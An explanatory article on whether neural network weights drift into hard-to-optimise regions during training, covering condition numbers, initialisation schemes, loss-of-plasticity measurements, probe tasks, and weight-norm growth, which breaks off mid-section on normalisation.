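# Do neural network weights drift into regions that are hard to optimise, and how is this measured?

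## What makes a set of weights hard to optimise from

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights until the function's outputs match a set of targets. A network that starts from random weights usually trains easily. When researchers keep training the same network on new targets, however, it often learns more slowly than it used to, sometimes so slowly that a new random network would overtake it. One explanation is that training moves the weights to values from which further training is difficult. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write that a network begins where it can adapt easily in any direction, but its parameters may later reach a part of the space that is "no longer as easy to navigate". Testing this explanation requires a way to distinguish good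 starting weights from bad ones.

### Gradient descent and the condition number

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each resulting number. Two common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Without activation functions, the layers would reduce to a single matrix and a single vector of offsets. But activation functions can also make learning fail, because a unit whose input falls on a flat part of the function (a "saturated" unit) passes back little or no information about how its weights should change.

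The loss is one number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Gradient descent lowers it by computing the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and moving a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − α × gradient

Here α is the step size, also called the learning rate. The gradient gives the direction of the step but not how far the slope stays about the same, which depends on the curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

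Gradient descent follows an exact formula when the loss is quadratic, which means it is shaped like a bowl. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article in the online journal Distill, shows that each step with learning rate α multiplies the remaining error along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − αλ. The error shrinks only if αλ is between 0 and 2.

The loss ½(100x² + y²) has its minimum at (0, 0) and curvatures of 100 and 1, so its condition number is 100. One step of gradient descent with step size α turns x into (1 − 100α)x and y into (1 − α)y. The x error shrinks only if α is below 0.02; at 0.021, each step multiplies x by −1.1 and the error grows without limit. At α = 0.01, the x error vanishes in one step, but y keeps 99% of its error each time and needs 459 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. The best fixed step size, 2/(100 + 1) or about 0.0198, still needs 231 steps to bring both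 errors down to 1%. If both curvatures were 100, one step at α = 0.01 would reach the minimum.

The bowl is hard to optimise because its two curvatures are unequal. Steepness alone is harmless, since a smaller step size compensates for it. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) argue that in networks, too, the step size has to suit the direction of fastest change, so progress stalls along the slowest directions. The difficulty also depends on the starting point. From (1, 0), gradient descent on the bowl above reaches the minimum in one step at α = 0.01, because all the error lies along the steep direction.

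The Hessian of a network's loss changes with the weights, unlike that of a quadratic bowl, so it makes sense to call a particular set of weights ill-conditioned. The same network on the same task may face something like a round bowl in one region of weight space and a narrow ravine in another. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue needs some care outside the quadratic case, because a network's Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues.

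### Singular values

The Hessian of a network with millions of weights takes a lot of computation to examine, so many researchers look at the singular values of the weight matrices instead. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and sends (1, −1) to itself. These two directions are perpendicular, and the stretching factors 3 and 1 are the matrix's singular values. The matrix turns a circle of inputs into an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. Its condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which here is 3.

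Singular values affect training because backpropagation carries the error backwards from the output by multiplying it by the transpose of each weight matrix, which has the same singular values as the original. An error signal that points along a weakly stretched direction is therefore weaker when it reaches the earlier layers. Depth compounds the effect. Ten copies of the small matrix in a row, with no activation functions between them, stretch one direction by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and leave the other unchanged.

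Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, tested whether this kind of imbalance slows learning by building it into fresh networks. They gave every weight matrix random directions, set d of its singular values to 1 and drew the rest at a scale of 0.00001, then rescaled each matrix to the same overall size so that size could not explain the result. The smaller d was, the more steps the networks needed to correctly classify every image in a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The experiment isolates the cause well, but its singular values were about 100,000 times apart, so it doesn't show how much the milder imbalances in an ordinary trained network would slow learning.

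### What initialisation is for

Newly initialised networks train easily because people spent years working out how to choose the starting weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that these weights need some randomness, because units that start identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. Choosing the scale of the weights is harder. If each layer multiplies its signal by a factor β, then L layers multiply it by β to the power L, so gradients vanish when β is below 1 and explode when it is above 1.

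Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out what variance random initial weights should have to keep signals steady across layers. The forward signal requires a variance of 1/inputs, and the backward signal requires 1/outputs, where inputs and outputs are the numbers of each for the layer. They compromised on 2/(inputs + outputs), now known as Xavier initialisation. In their tanh networks, the older rule of thumb cut the variance of the activations roughly in half at every layer, whereas the new one preserved about 80% of it. At those rates, about 3% of the variance remains after five layers under the older rule, compared with about 33% under the new one.

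Their derivation treats the activation function as a straight line, which is wrong for ReLU, since it discards half of its input on average. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) corrected for this by doubling the variance to 2 over the number of inputs, a scheme now called Kaiming initialisation. The correction is only a factor of √2 per layer in the size of the weights. In a 22-layer network it made little difference: both schemes trained, and Kaiming's error began to fall somewhat earlier. At 30 layers, where the shortfall would compound to about one part in 33,000, the Xavier network stalled completely and the Kaiming network trained. (The 30-layer network still ended up less accurate than a 14-layer one. A good start makes progress possible and guarantees nothing about the result.)

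Both schemes control the average stretching, but a random matrix with the right variance still stretches some directions more than others. Orthogonal initialisation removes this inequality by making the rows of each matrix perpendicular and of equal length, so that all the singular values are the same. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that, in networks without activation functions, orthogonal starts make the learning time independent of depth, while scaled random matrices do not. In networks with activation functions, simply switching to orthogonal weights had given mixed results, according to *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017).

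Ordinary training doesn't preserve any of these properties. Glorot and Bengio pointed out that their variance formulas stop applying once training begins, because the weights are no longer independent of the activations. Gradient descent reduces the current loss, whether or not the resulting weights are easy to optimise further. This rarely matters on a single fixed task, but it matters more on a sequence of tasks because, as Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, the solution to one task becomes the initialisation for the next.

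They give a small example of weights that solve one task perfectly but are a poor starting point for the next. A network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. The first unit reads the first input with weight 1, and the output ignores that unit. The second unit reads the second input with a small weight a, and the output reads that unit with the same weight. The first task is to output 0 for the input (1, 0), which the network does exactly. The second task is to output 1 for the input (0, 1). The network outputs a², which is close to zero, so the error is large. But the gradient for each of the two small weights is proportional to the other, so both gradients are tiny.

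Lewandowski and colleagues say the delay, in steps, is proportional to 1/a, the condition number of the first weight matrix. That looks too pessimistic. While a is small, each step multiplies it by roughly 1 + α, so it grows exponentially and the delay is proportional to the logarithm of 1/a. At a step size of 0.1, getting halfway to the target takes about 72 steps from a = 0.001 and about 145 from a = 0.000001, so making the condition number a thousand times worse only doubles the delay. Kastner and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same logarithmic form for two-layer networks without activation functions, when the new task needs exactly the directions that the old weights had left small. If a is exactly zero, both gradients are zero and the network never learns the second task, although its solution to the first is just as good.

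### Trainability and loss of plasticity

Trainability is how far an optimiser can lower the training loss from a given set of weights within a fixed number of steps. Loss of plasticity is a fall in trainability during training, usually judged against a freshly initialised network of the same design.

Researchers turn this into a number in several ways. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, start the optimiser from the weights in question, run it on a randomly drawn objective, and record the final loss, averaged over many such draws. Plasticity is a fixed baseline minus that average, and subtracting the value for the initial weights from the value for the trained ones gives the change. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, use instead the share of the starting loss that k gradient steps remove:

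k-step gain = (loss before − expected loss after k steps) / loss before

Final loss and the share of the starting loss that training removes can rank weights differently. Suppose one set of weights goes from a loss of 1.0 to 0.2 on a task, and another goes from 0.1 to 0.05. The second ends with the lower loss, but training removed 80% of the first's loss and only 50% of the second's. Rosseau and colleagues refine the share by first subtracting the lowest loss that any weights could reach in that architecture, so that a network does not score badly merely for being too small for the task. This separates trainability from capacity. Lyle and colleagues remark that a billion-parameter network may have the capacity to represent almost anything and still be untrainable if all its units have saturated.

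Loss of plasticity, a reduced ability to learn new skills, is also distinct from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a second task makes a network worse at the first. A network can have either problem without the other.

Some papers use "loss of plasticity" both for difficulty in optimising and for poor generalisation, meaning poor performance on data outside the training set. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on a long sequence of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. Early on, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model or worse. Because the test images were held back from training, the decline could reflect trouble fitting the training images, trouble applying what was learned from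 them to new images, or both. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a network that can no longer make effective updates will also fail to adapt in the wider sense, but that a network may keep fitting new data and still generalise poorly. A drop in test accuracy is therefore weak evidence about trainability unless the training loss also rises.

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift, a term from neuroscience, as change in the neural activity that represents a task while performance on the task stays the same. For example, zebra finches repeat a well-learned song with hardly any variation, while the responses of the neurons that drive it can slowly change. The drift hypothesis uses "drift" differently, to mean movement of the weights towards regions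 with lower trainability. A network's weights and internal activity could change a great deal without any such movement.

### Relative to a task, an optimiser and a budget

How hard a set of weights is to optimise from depends on the task. Wang and colleagues constructed weights that look nearly ideal by several standard measures, but from which gradient descent makes no progress on one particular regression task. On the same task, a single well-chosen step from a sufficiently wide random network removes almost all of the loss. The construction is artificial, as they acknowledge, but it shows that those measures alone can't guarantee that a set of weights will be easy to optimise from.

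The size of the change between tasks also matters. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise random labels for images, then repeatedly changed a fraction of the labels, keeping the total amount of relabelling the same whatever the fraction. Changing 1% at a time did little harm, while changing 10% at a time caused a much faster decline. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), making the transitions between tasks gradual gave the highest test accuracy of all the methods compared on images with shuffled pixels.

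The stretched bowl example shows that difficulty also depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent needs 231 steps at best to bring both errors below 1%. Momentum, which adds a decaying memory of past gradients to each step, needs about 45 when tuned to the bowl. An optimiser that rescaled each direction by its curvature would need one step.

Adam's memory of past gradients can also destabilise training. This widely used optimiser keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Under the usual settings, the first average responds much faster, so if a change of task suddenly makes the gradients a hundred times larger, Adam's updates are about 6.5 times their normal size ten steps later. In 2023 experiments by Lyle and colleagues, a small network that had memorised random labels diverged in this way soon after the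 labels changed, and most of its ReLU units went dead. Increasing the constant added to the denominator and making the second average respond faster prevented the divergence.

When stale averages in the optimiser damage the weights, it is hard to tell afterwards which of the two caused the failure. Some researchers count the optimiser's state as part of the starting point, while others clear it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) resets the optimiser at the start of every task, so any remaining decline has to come from the weights. This is the cleaner design for testing the drift hypothesis, which is a claim about weights.

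Whether a set of weights counts as hard to optimise from also depends on the number of steps allowed. With a step size of 0.01, the y error in the bowl is still 37% after 100 steps but below 0.01% after 1,000. Lyle and colleagues chose 2,000 steps in 2023 because freshly initialised networks could solve their test objectives in that time. Allowing many more steps might have hidden differences that were visible at 2,000.

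The difficulty can also be temporary. In Glorot and Bengio's networks with four hidden layers and a sigmoid activation (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1), the top layer saturated almost at once and slowed all learning, then began to recover by itself around the hundredth pass of training. With five hidden layers, it did not recover during the run. Lyle and colleagues' 2024 definition recognises that a network may enter an ill-conditioned region and later escape. They add that even temporary difficulty can be serious in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and its current behaviour determines the data it will learn from next. A single measurement cannot distinguish temporary difficulty from lasting difficulty, so experimenters need to test the weights at many points during training.

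## The drift hypothesis and how it is tested directly

The drift hypothesis combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Trainability falls over the course of training.
- The cause is where the weights have ended up, rather than harder tasks, stale optimiser averages or anything else that changes along the way.
- Gradient descent moves the weights towards such places more than random movement of the same size would.

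The first claim could be true without the other two. If later tasks were harder, performance would fall even if nothing were wrong with the weights. If any movement away from a carefully chosen initialisation did equal damage, the weights would be the cause, but gradient descent would have no special tendency to lead to bad regions.

### Long sequences of tasks

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that accuracy falls over a long series of tasks, using a test called Continual ImageNet. In each task, a network learned to distinguish two of 1,000 classes of photographs, which can form about half a million pairs. It passed 250 times through 1,200 small training images, classified 200 new ones, then moved on to another pair. The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder on average than early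 ones. By the 2,000th task, accuracy had dropped from nearly 90% to 77%, about the level of a linear model. At the smaller step sizes, accuracy rose over the first few tasks before it fell, so a trained network can for a while be a better starting point than a new one.

The experimenters reset the output layer to zero at every change of task. They recount that an earlier study by Chaudhry and colleagues added new outputs for each task and kept the old ones, and that most of the apparent loss of plasticity disappeared without the old outputs. The reset avoids this confound, but it also signals to the learner when a task has changed.

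Another test by Dohare and colleagues, Online Permuted MNIST, measures the speed of learning more directly than accuracy on held-out images, which also reflects generalisation. Each task shuffles the pixels of all 60,000 MNIST digits according to one random rule. The network sees each shuffled image once, and its score is the share it classifies correctly as they arrive, so a network that learns the new arrangement quickly scores higher. Across 800 tasks, the score first rose and then fell steadily. Networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer all declined to some degree, the smaller ones most. The score also fell whether the shuffling rule changed every 10,000 images or every million.

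A network can decline from an early peak and still do better than a fresh one, so the same group also compared the two directly. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images of 100 kinds of object. An 18-layer network began with five classes and received five more at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network was ahead at first, fell behind after about 40 classes, and finished 5% less accurate. This effect is much smaller than in Continual ImageNet, although this network was trained with several standard stabilising techniques.

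Dohare and colleagues infer that the weights must be responsible, since nothing else in the learner differs between the first task and the last. The inference is sound for Permuted MNIST, because plain gradient descent carries only the weights forward. The optimiser in Continual ImageNet also used momentum, but a gradient's contribution to it shrinks to about 0.5% after 50 steps, and each task lasted 3,000 steps.

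The inference does not show why those weights are a bad place to start. A network that has just finished a task makes confident predictions, and it has to undo them before it can fit new labels, which takes time even if the weights are well conditioned. Separating this effect from poor conditioning requires a test that treats trained and untrained networks alike.

### Probe tasks

Lyle and colleagues designed such a test in 2023. Every 5,000 steps, they paused training, copied the weights, trained the copy on a random new objective for 2,000 steps, and recorded the final loss. They did this for ten objectives in all, then resumed the original training from the saved weights. The test needs a lot of compute because every 5,000 steps of ordinary training require 20,000 steps of probing.

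In symbols, their definition of plasticity (a baseline minus the average final loss) is

P(θₜ) = b − E[ℓ(θₜ*)]

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t steps of training, θₜ* for the weights the optimiser reaches when it starts from θₜ and trains on a probe task with loss ℓ, and E for the average over probe tasks. For a regression task, the baseline b can be the variance of the targets, which is the loss of a model that always outputs their mean. The choice of b doesn't affect the change in plasticity, because b cancels in P(θₜ) − P(θ₀). For example, suppose the baseline is 0.5, and the average loss at the end of the probe tasks is 0.05 for a fresh network and 0.20 for a trained one. Their plasticities are 0.45 and 0.30, so training has reduced plasticity by 0.15.

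The probe targets come from a second network of the same design with new random weights ω:

g(x) = a + sin(100,000 × f(x; ω))

Because the random network's output is multiplied by 100,000 before taking the sine, two images whose outputs differ by only 0.00003 can receive targets at opposite ends of the range. The trained network therefore can't use similarities between images and has to memorise the targets. The constant a is set to the trained network's current average prediction, because a network whose predictions had moved far from zero would otherwise start at a disadvantage.

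Lyle and colleagues chose arbitrary targets because nobody knows what future tasks will be, and they acknowledge that another distribution of targets might give different numbers. Wang and colleagues' k-step gain instead measures progress on one particular task of interest. The two measures could give different results, since a network could be slow to memorise noise but still quick to learn something related to what it already knows.

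They applied the probe to reinforcement-learning agents that learned to predict the reward for each of ten responses to an image. In the simplest version, the agent received a reward of 1 when its response matched the image's label. The training targets depended partly on an older copy of the network's own predictions, so they kept shifting even though the images and rewards stayed the same. When a convolutional network started from an early checkpoint, its probe loss fell quickly to a low value. From later checkpoints, the loss fell more slowly and erratically.

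The slopes of these curves became shallower, as one would expect from ill-conditioned weights. If the weights had been caught in a poor local minimum, the loss would have dropped and then stopped at a high plateau. The runs lasted only 2,000 steps, so they can't show where the slow curves would eventually have ended. The optimiser's memory does not seem to explain the slowdown. Clearing it at intervals during training did not improve the probe results, but resetting the network's last layer did.

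The comparison is still flawed, because matching the average prediction doesn't match the starting loss. With these targets, the starting loss is roughly the variance of the network's current predictions plus the variance of the sine, which is 0.5. A fresh network whose predictions hardly vary starts with a loss near 0.5, while a trained network whose predictions have a variance of 10 starts near 10.5 and must unlearn its old predictions as well as fit the new targets.

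Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, removed this difference by placing each target close to the network's current prediction for that input:

y = f(x; θ) + sin(ε), with ε drawn at random between 0 and 2π

Every checkpoint now starts with about the same loss, and the score is the fraction of it that the optimiser removes within the budget.

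Trainability still fell under the revised test. The experiments used agents that learned to control simulated bodies, such as a walking humanoid and a running four-legged robot, over a million steps. In the two hardest settings, where the agents received noisy observations, trainability fell most very early in training, which doesn't fit the idea that weights deteriorate slowly over hundreds of tasks. Some agents had all their weights re-randomised every 200,000 steps. Their trainability fell again after each reset, but by less each time. Fresh networks therefore lost less trainability when trained on later data than on early data, which suggests that the loss depends on what a network learns from and not only on how long it trains.

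Bordne and Biedenkapp also compared the probe scores with the agents' final performance. On the four-legged robot, most of the runs that never improved on random behaviour had suffered a catastrophic loss of plasticity. But on the easiest task, the less trainable networks tended to do slightly better. So the probe can detect a real change in the weights that makes no practical difference to performance on the task.

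### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Gradient descent provably cannot escape some regions of weight space. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. One contains frozen units, which are saturated on every input and so stop learning. The other contains cloned units, which produce the same outputs and receive the same error signals, so their updates keep them identical. This is also why a network must not begin with identical weights.

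In geometric terms, a region is a trap if the gradient at every point in it runs along the region. If the region is also flat, like a plane inside a larger space, finite steps can't leave it. Cloned units stay trapped in this way whatever the task or the order of the data. This is true even with Adam, if its running averages are reset when the units become clones. Frozen units are less permanent, because new inputs may push a unit back onto a sloping part of its activation function.

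To test the theory, Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network, duplicated its units to make a wider network that computed the same function, and continued training. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the wider network never used its extra weights and followed the same path as the small one. But in fully connected networks, adding noise 1% as large as the gradient for a single step was enough for the weights to begin leaving this restricted region. Vision transformers, a more elaborate kind of image network, also left the region after a small disturbance but stayed close to it.

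This shows clearly that the location of the weights can by itself prevent learning. The experimenters put the weights there by hand, however, so it is less clear how often training reaches such a location. Ordinary training is more likely to produce nearly identical units than exact clones, and near-clones receive slightly different gradients. A network stuck in an exact trap should also level off at whatever loss a smaller network could reach, but the curves from 2023 kept falling, only more slowly. Exact traps may be the extreme case of a more common problem, in which training slows down near a trap.

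### Gradient descent and a random walk

The remaining claim is that moving the weights in almost any direction from their initial values may make a network harder to optimise, because initialisation is carefully tuned. Lyle and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two copies of a network that started from the same random weights. They trained one by gradient descent on a reinforcement-learning version of MNIST. Each time that copy took a step, they moved the other the same distance in a random direction.

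They then compared the loss surface around the two sets of weights. For this they didn't use the training loss, which would obviously differ between a trained and an untrained network. They used the loss for shifting each network's current outputs by random amounts, and estimated the eigenvalues of its Hessian. They also computed the gradient separately for each of 512 inputs and took the cosine between every pair of gradients:

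C[i, j] = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|)

A negative cosine means a step that reduces the loss on one input increases it on the other. If many pairs conflict, the network makes little progress on the whole set.

The largest curvature of the loss surface rose in both networks, whether the weights moved by gradient descent or by a random walk. But the extreme eigenvalues grew significantly faster under gradient descent, and only the trained network developed conflicting gradients. Lyle and colleagues conclude that gradient descent "can push the parameters" towards regions where new objectives are harder to optimise than in those a random walk would reach.

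The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it measured curvature and gradient conflict but did not train the network from the end of the random walk on probe tasks to test how fast it would learn. Second, greater sharpness slows learning only if the flatter directions have not become steeper in proportion.

The other weakness is that steps of equal length can add up to different distances. Random steps in a space with very many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so after 10,000 of them a network is only about 100 step lengths from where it began. Steps all in the same direction would take it 10,000 step lengths away. Gradient descent lies between the two, and its successive steps often point in similar directions. The trained network may therefore have been much further from its initial weights than the randomly moved one, and some of the difference in curvature may reflect distance rather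 than direction. Probing two networks at the same distance from initialisation would be a better test.

Random movement can do harm. When Dohare and colleagues shrank the weights slightly at each step and added a little noise, they almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on Permuted MNIST, but too much noise made that loss much more severe. Gradient descent might do more harm than random movement because, as Joudaki and colleagues argue, it tends to compress a network's features into fewer dimensions. This helps the network generalise on the current task, but brings its units closer to being redundant. This is a plausible mechanism for the third claim, though the direct evidence for it remains thin.

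### Pretraining often speeds up later learning

People routinely pretrain a network on a large dataset and then adapt it to a smaller one, a step known as fine-tuning. Pretraining should be a bad idea if training generally made weights harder to optimise from. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with randomly initialised ones on four new datasets: photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. The pretrained networks converged much faster on all four.

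The pretrained network may train faster because it already has useful features, such as detectors for edges and textures, in which case its advantage would be little evidence about conditioning. To test this, the experimenters cut the new images into blocks and shuffled them, using smaller and smaller blocks until they were shuffling single pixels, which destroys all visual features. They measured speed by the average training accuracy over 100 passes through the data. As the blocks shrank, the randomly initialised networks slowed drastically, while the pretrained ones kept roughly the same speed.

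This result is direct evidence against any claim that training always lowers trainability, because it concerns how fast a network fits its training data. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to low-level statistics of the data, such as the distribution of pixel values, which shuffling preserves. The weights of pretrained networks also had less far to move. On the photographs, fine-tuned weights finished about 165 from the pretrained ones, while two networks trained from different random weights finished about 815 apart.

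Pretraining on random labels can help too. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. In one configuration, the pretrained network learned the second set faster than a freshly initialised network did, whether the new labels were real or random. With a different initialisation scale and a different number of random classes, it learned more slowly than the fresh network.

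Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can change the effective step size. This did not fully explain the speed-up, because an advantage remained when they scaled the weights back to their initial norm after pretraining. They trace part of the advantage to the first layer, where the weights come to vary most along the same directions as the image data. The slowdown came from the later layers, which became so specialised to the first set of labels that more of their ReLU units were inactive on the second. Both effects can occur in the same network, and whether pretraining helps depends on which is stronger.

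*Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018) provides an even more direct counterexample. After a network had memorised random labels, it memorised a reshuffled set much faster than the first. Yet repeated relabelling is also a standard way to cause loss of plasticity. The number of repetitions may explain part of the disagreement. In both Continual ImageNet and CIFAR-100, earlier training helped at first and harmed only later. Most pretraining experiments change the task only once, so they would show the benefit but end before any decline.

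The first task also matters. Lyle and colleagues contrast pretraining on a suitable objective, which speeds up adaptation, with training on unsuitable objectives, which damages it. The hypothesis then becomes that some kinds of training, continued for long enough, move weights into regions where the network is harder to train. This version is consistent with the evidence from pretraining, but it predicts very little unless it specifies which kinds of training have this effect.

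### Abrupt and gradual change

Many of the experiments that show a severe loss of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to an unrelated one. Real data seldom change like that. For instance, the meaning of a word usually shifts over years, while people use both the old and new senses.

Lyle and colleagues' 2024 relabelling experiment bears directly on the drift hypothesis. They changed between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels at a time, over the equivalent of 40 rounds of 100,000 steps, so a 1% change would occur about every 1,000 steps. Small changes did far less harm than large ones, and the pattern was similar for all three activation functions they tried. The total amount of relabelling was held equal, so the extra harm from large changes must have come from their suddenness.

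*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* extended this by inserting intermediate tasks. With random labels on MNIST, an ordinary network fell from perfect training accuracy to chance level after about 50 abrupt changes. In the gradual version, the target for each image faded from its old label to an equal mixture of all ten labels, and then to its new label. When each transition took 50 small steps, the network kept near-perfect accuracy. With two steps, it did better than under abrupt change but still declined. In the main comparison, the gradual method still had a minor loss after the 35th task.

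Gradualness may not be the only reason the method preserves trainability. Halfway through each transition, the network trains on targets that express complete uncertainty, which may help it discard its confident old predictions before it trains on the new labels. Another version of the method, used for text tasks, avoids such targets by mixing examples from the old and new tasks in changing proportions. It also preserved trainability, so the benefit doesn't depend on fading the labels.

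The same paper offers a theorem to explain the results. If the loss surface changes only slightly at each step, weights near the bottom of a basin stay inside it as it moves, and gradient descent can follow the basin indefinitely. The proof assumes that the basin is bowl-shaped, with some curvature in every direction, and that each change of task amounts to a slight linear transformation of the weights. Neither assumption is realistic for a large network, whose loss typically has many nearly flat directions, so the theorem is best read as an illustration of how gradual change could help.

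Sudden changes therefore make loss of plasticity worse, and experiments that rely on them probably exaggerate how serious it would be elsewhere. But networks can also lose plasticity without sudden changes. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a small regression problem in which one bit of the input pattern flipped at long intervals and the rule that produced the targets stayed fixed. Over three million examples, the error eventually rose for all six activation functions they tested, and for ReLU and tanh it reached the level of a linear model. The networks had only five hidden units, too few to represent the rule, so they had to keep adjusting as the inputs changed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues have since observed loss of plasticity in language models trained on data that did not change.

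Training on a single unchanging task can also make a network slower to learn the next one, if the targets share a large offset. In another 2024 experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on a fixed set of random targets for MNIST images, with a constant added to every target, and then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant had been, the more slowly the networks learned the new targets, whether or not these included it. One direction in the networks' features had come to represent the constant and was much larger than the others, so training on the new targets began from a badly conditioned starting point.

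## Growth of weight norms

Weights usually get larger during training, and their size is easy to compute, so it is a natural first thing to check for drift. Growth can slow learning by making the loss too sensitive to weight changes in some networks and not sensitive enough in others.

### Three measures of size

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, so its Frobenius norm is √10, or about 3.16, and its spectral norm is 3. Distance from initialisation is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the current weights and the starting ones, ‖W − W₀‖.

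Matrices that act very differently can have the same Frobenius norm or the same spectral norm. A 100 × 100 matrix that stretches every direction by a factor of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10. So does a matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and flattens the other 99, although almost no information can pass through it. The spectral norms of these two matrices differ (1 and 10), but a matrix that stretches all 100 directions by a factor of 10 also has a spectral norm of 10. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, point out that controlling either norm has a similar effect as long as no single singular value dominates. They prefer the Frobenius norm partly because controlling it takes much less computation for large matrices.

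Distance from initialisation can be even more misleading. Shuffling the hidden units of a random network, along with their connections, changes neither its function nor its trainability, but moves the weights by about √2 times their norm. Setting all the weights and offsets to zero moves the weights less, by a distance equal to their norm, but gradient descent can then never change the weights.

### Larger weights can sharpen the loss

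The network f(x) = w₂w₁x has two weights and no activation function. If it is trained to output 1 when x is 1, its loss is ½(w₂w₁ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x, so both have zero loss. At any such minimum, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The larger eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the step size is below 2 divided by the sharpness, so the limit is 1 at (1, 1) and about 0.02 at (10, 0.1).

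In a ReLU network, you can scale one layer up and the next layer down by the same factor without changing the function, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp.

The smaller maximum step size slows training when other weights have to use the same step size. It wouldn't matter if the network had only these two weights. At the same step size, one step of gradient descent changes the output about fifty times as much near (10, 0.1) as near (1, 1), so a step size fifty times smaller corrects an error just as fast. Now suppose that a second, separate pair of weights is still near (1, 1). A step size of 0.01 removes nearly all of a small error in the first pair in one step, but leaves 98% of an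 error in the second, which takes about 230 steps to fall to 1% of its original size. If the step size instead stays at the value that suited the initial weights, the first pair becomes unstable.

Gradient descent can sometimes recover from instability. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* that, for this kind of loss, it converges from almost every starting point at step sizes up to nearly twice the usual limit. The weights leave the sharp minimum and settle at a flatter one. From a start near (10, 0.1), for example, a step size of 0.038 leads to a minimum with a sharpness of at most about 52. The proof covers only very simple models, so it offers limited reassurance about deep networks.

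With more layers, the total norm is also only a rough guide to sharpness. With three weights in a row, (10, 1, 0.1) and (10, 10, 0.01) both compute f(x) = x. Their norms are about 10 and 14, but their sharpness is about 100 and 10,000. The second is much sharper because its last weight is very small, so the other two have to be large to compensate. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows more generally that a minimum can be arbitrarily sharp if one layer's norm is low enough.

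### Normalisation and the effective step size

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which bring the numbers passing through them to a standard scale. Layer normalisation takes the inputs to all the units in a layer for one example, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalisation does this for one unit across a batch of examples. If all the weights feeding into such a layer triple, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and the output stays the same. The network is then scale-invariant in those weights, meaning that only their direction affects its output. Scale-invariant weights are common. In *AdamP*, Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020) count 95.5% of the parameters in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, as scale-invariant.

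The gradient for scale-invariant weights is always perpendicular to the weights themselves, because moving along the weight vector w changes only its length and leaves the loss unchanged. A step of gradient descent and the old weight vector therefore form two sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new weight vector is the hypotenuse:

‖new w‖² = ‖w‖² + α² ‖gradient‖²

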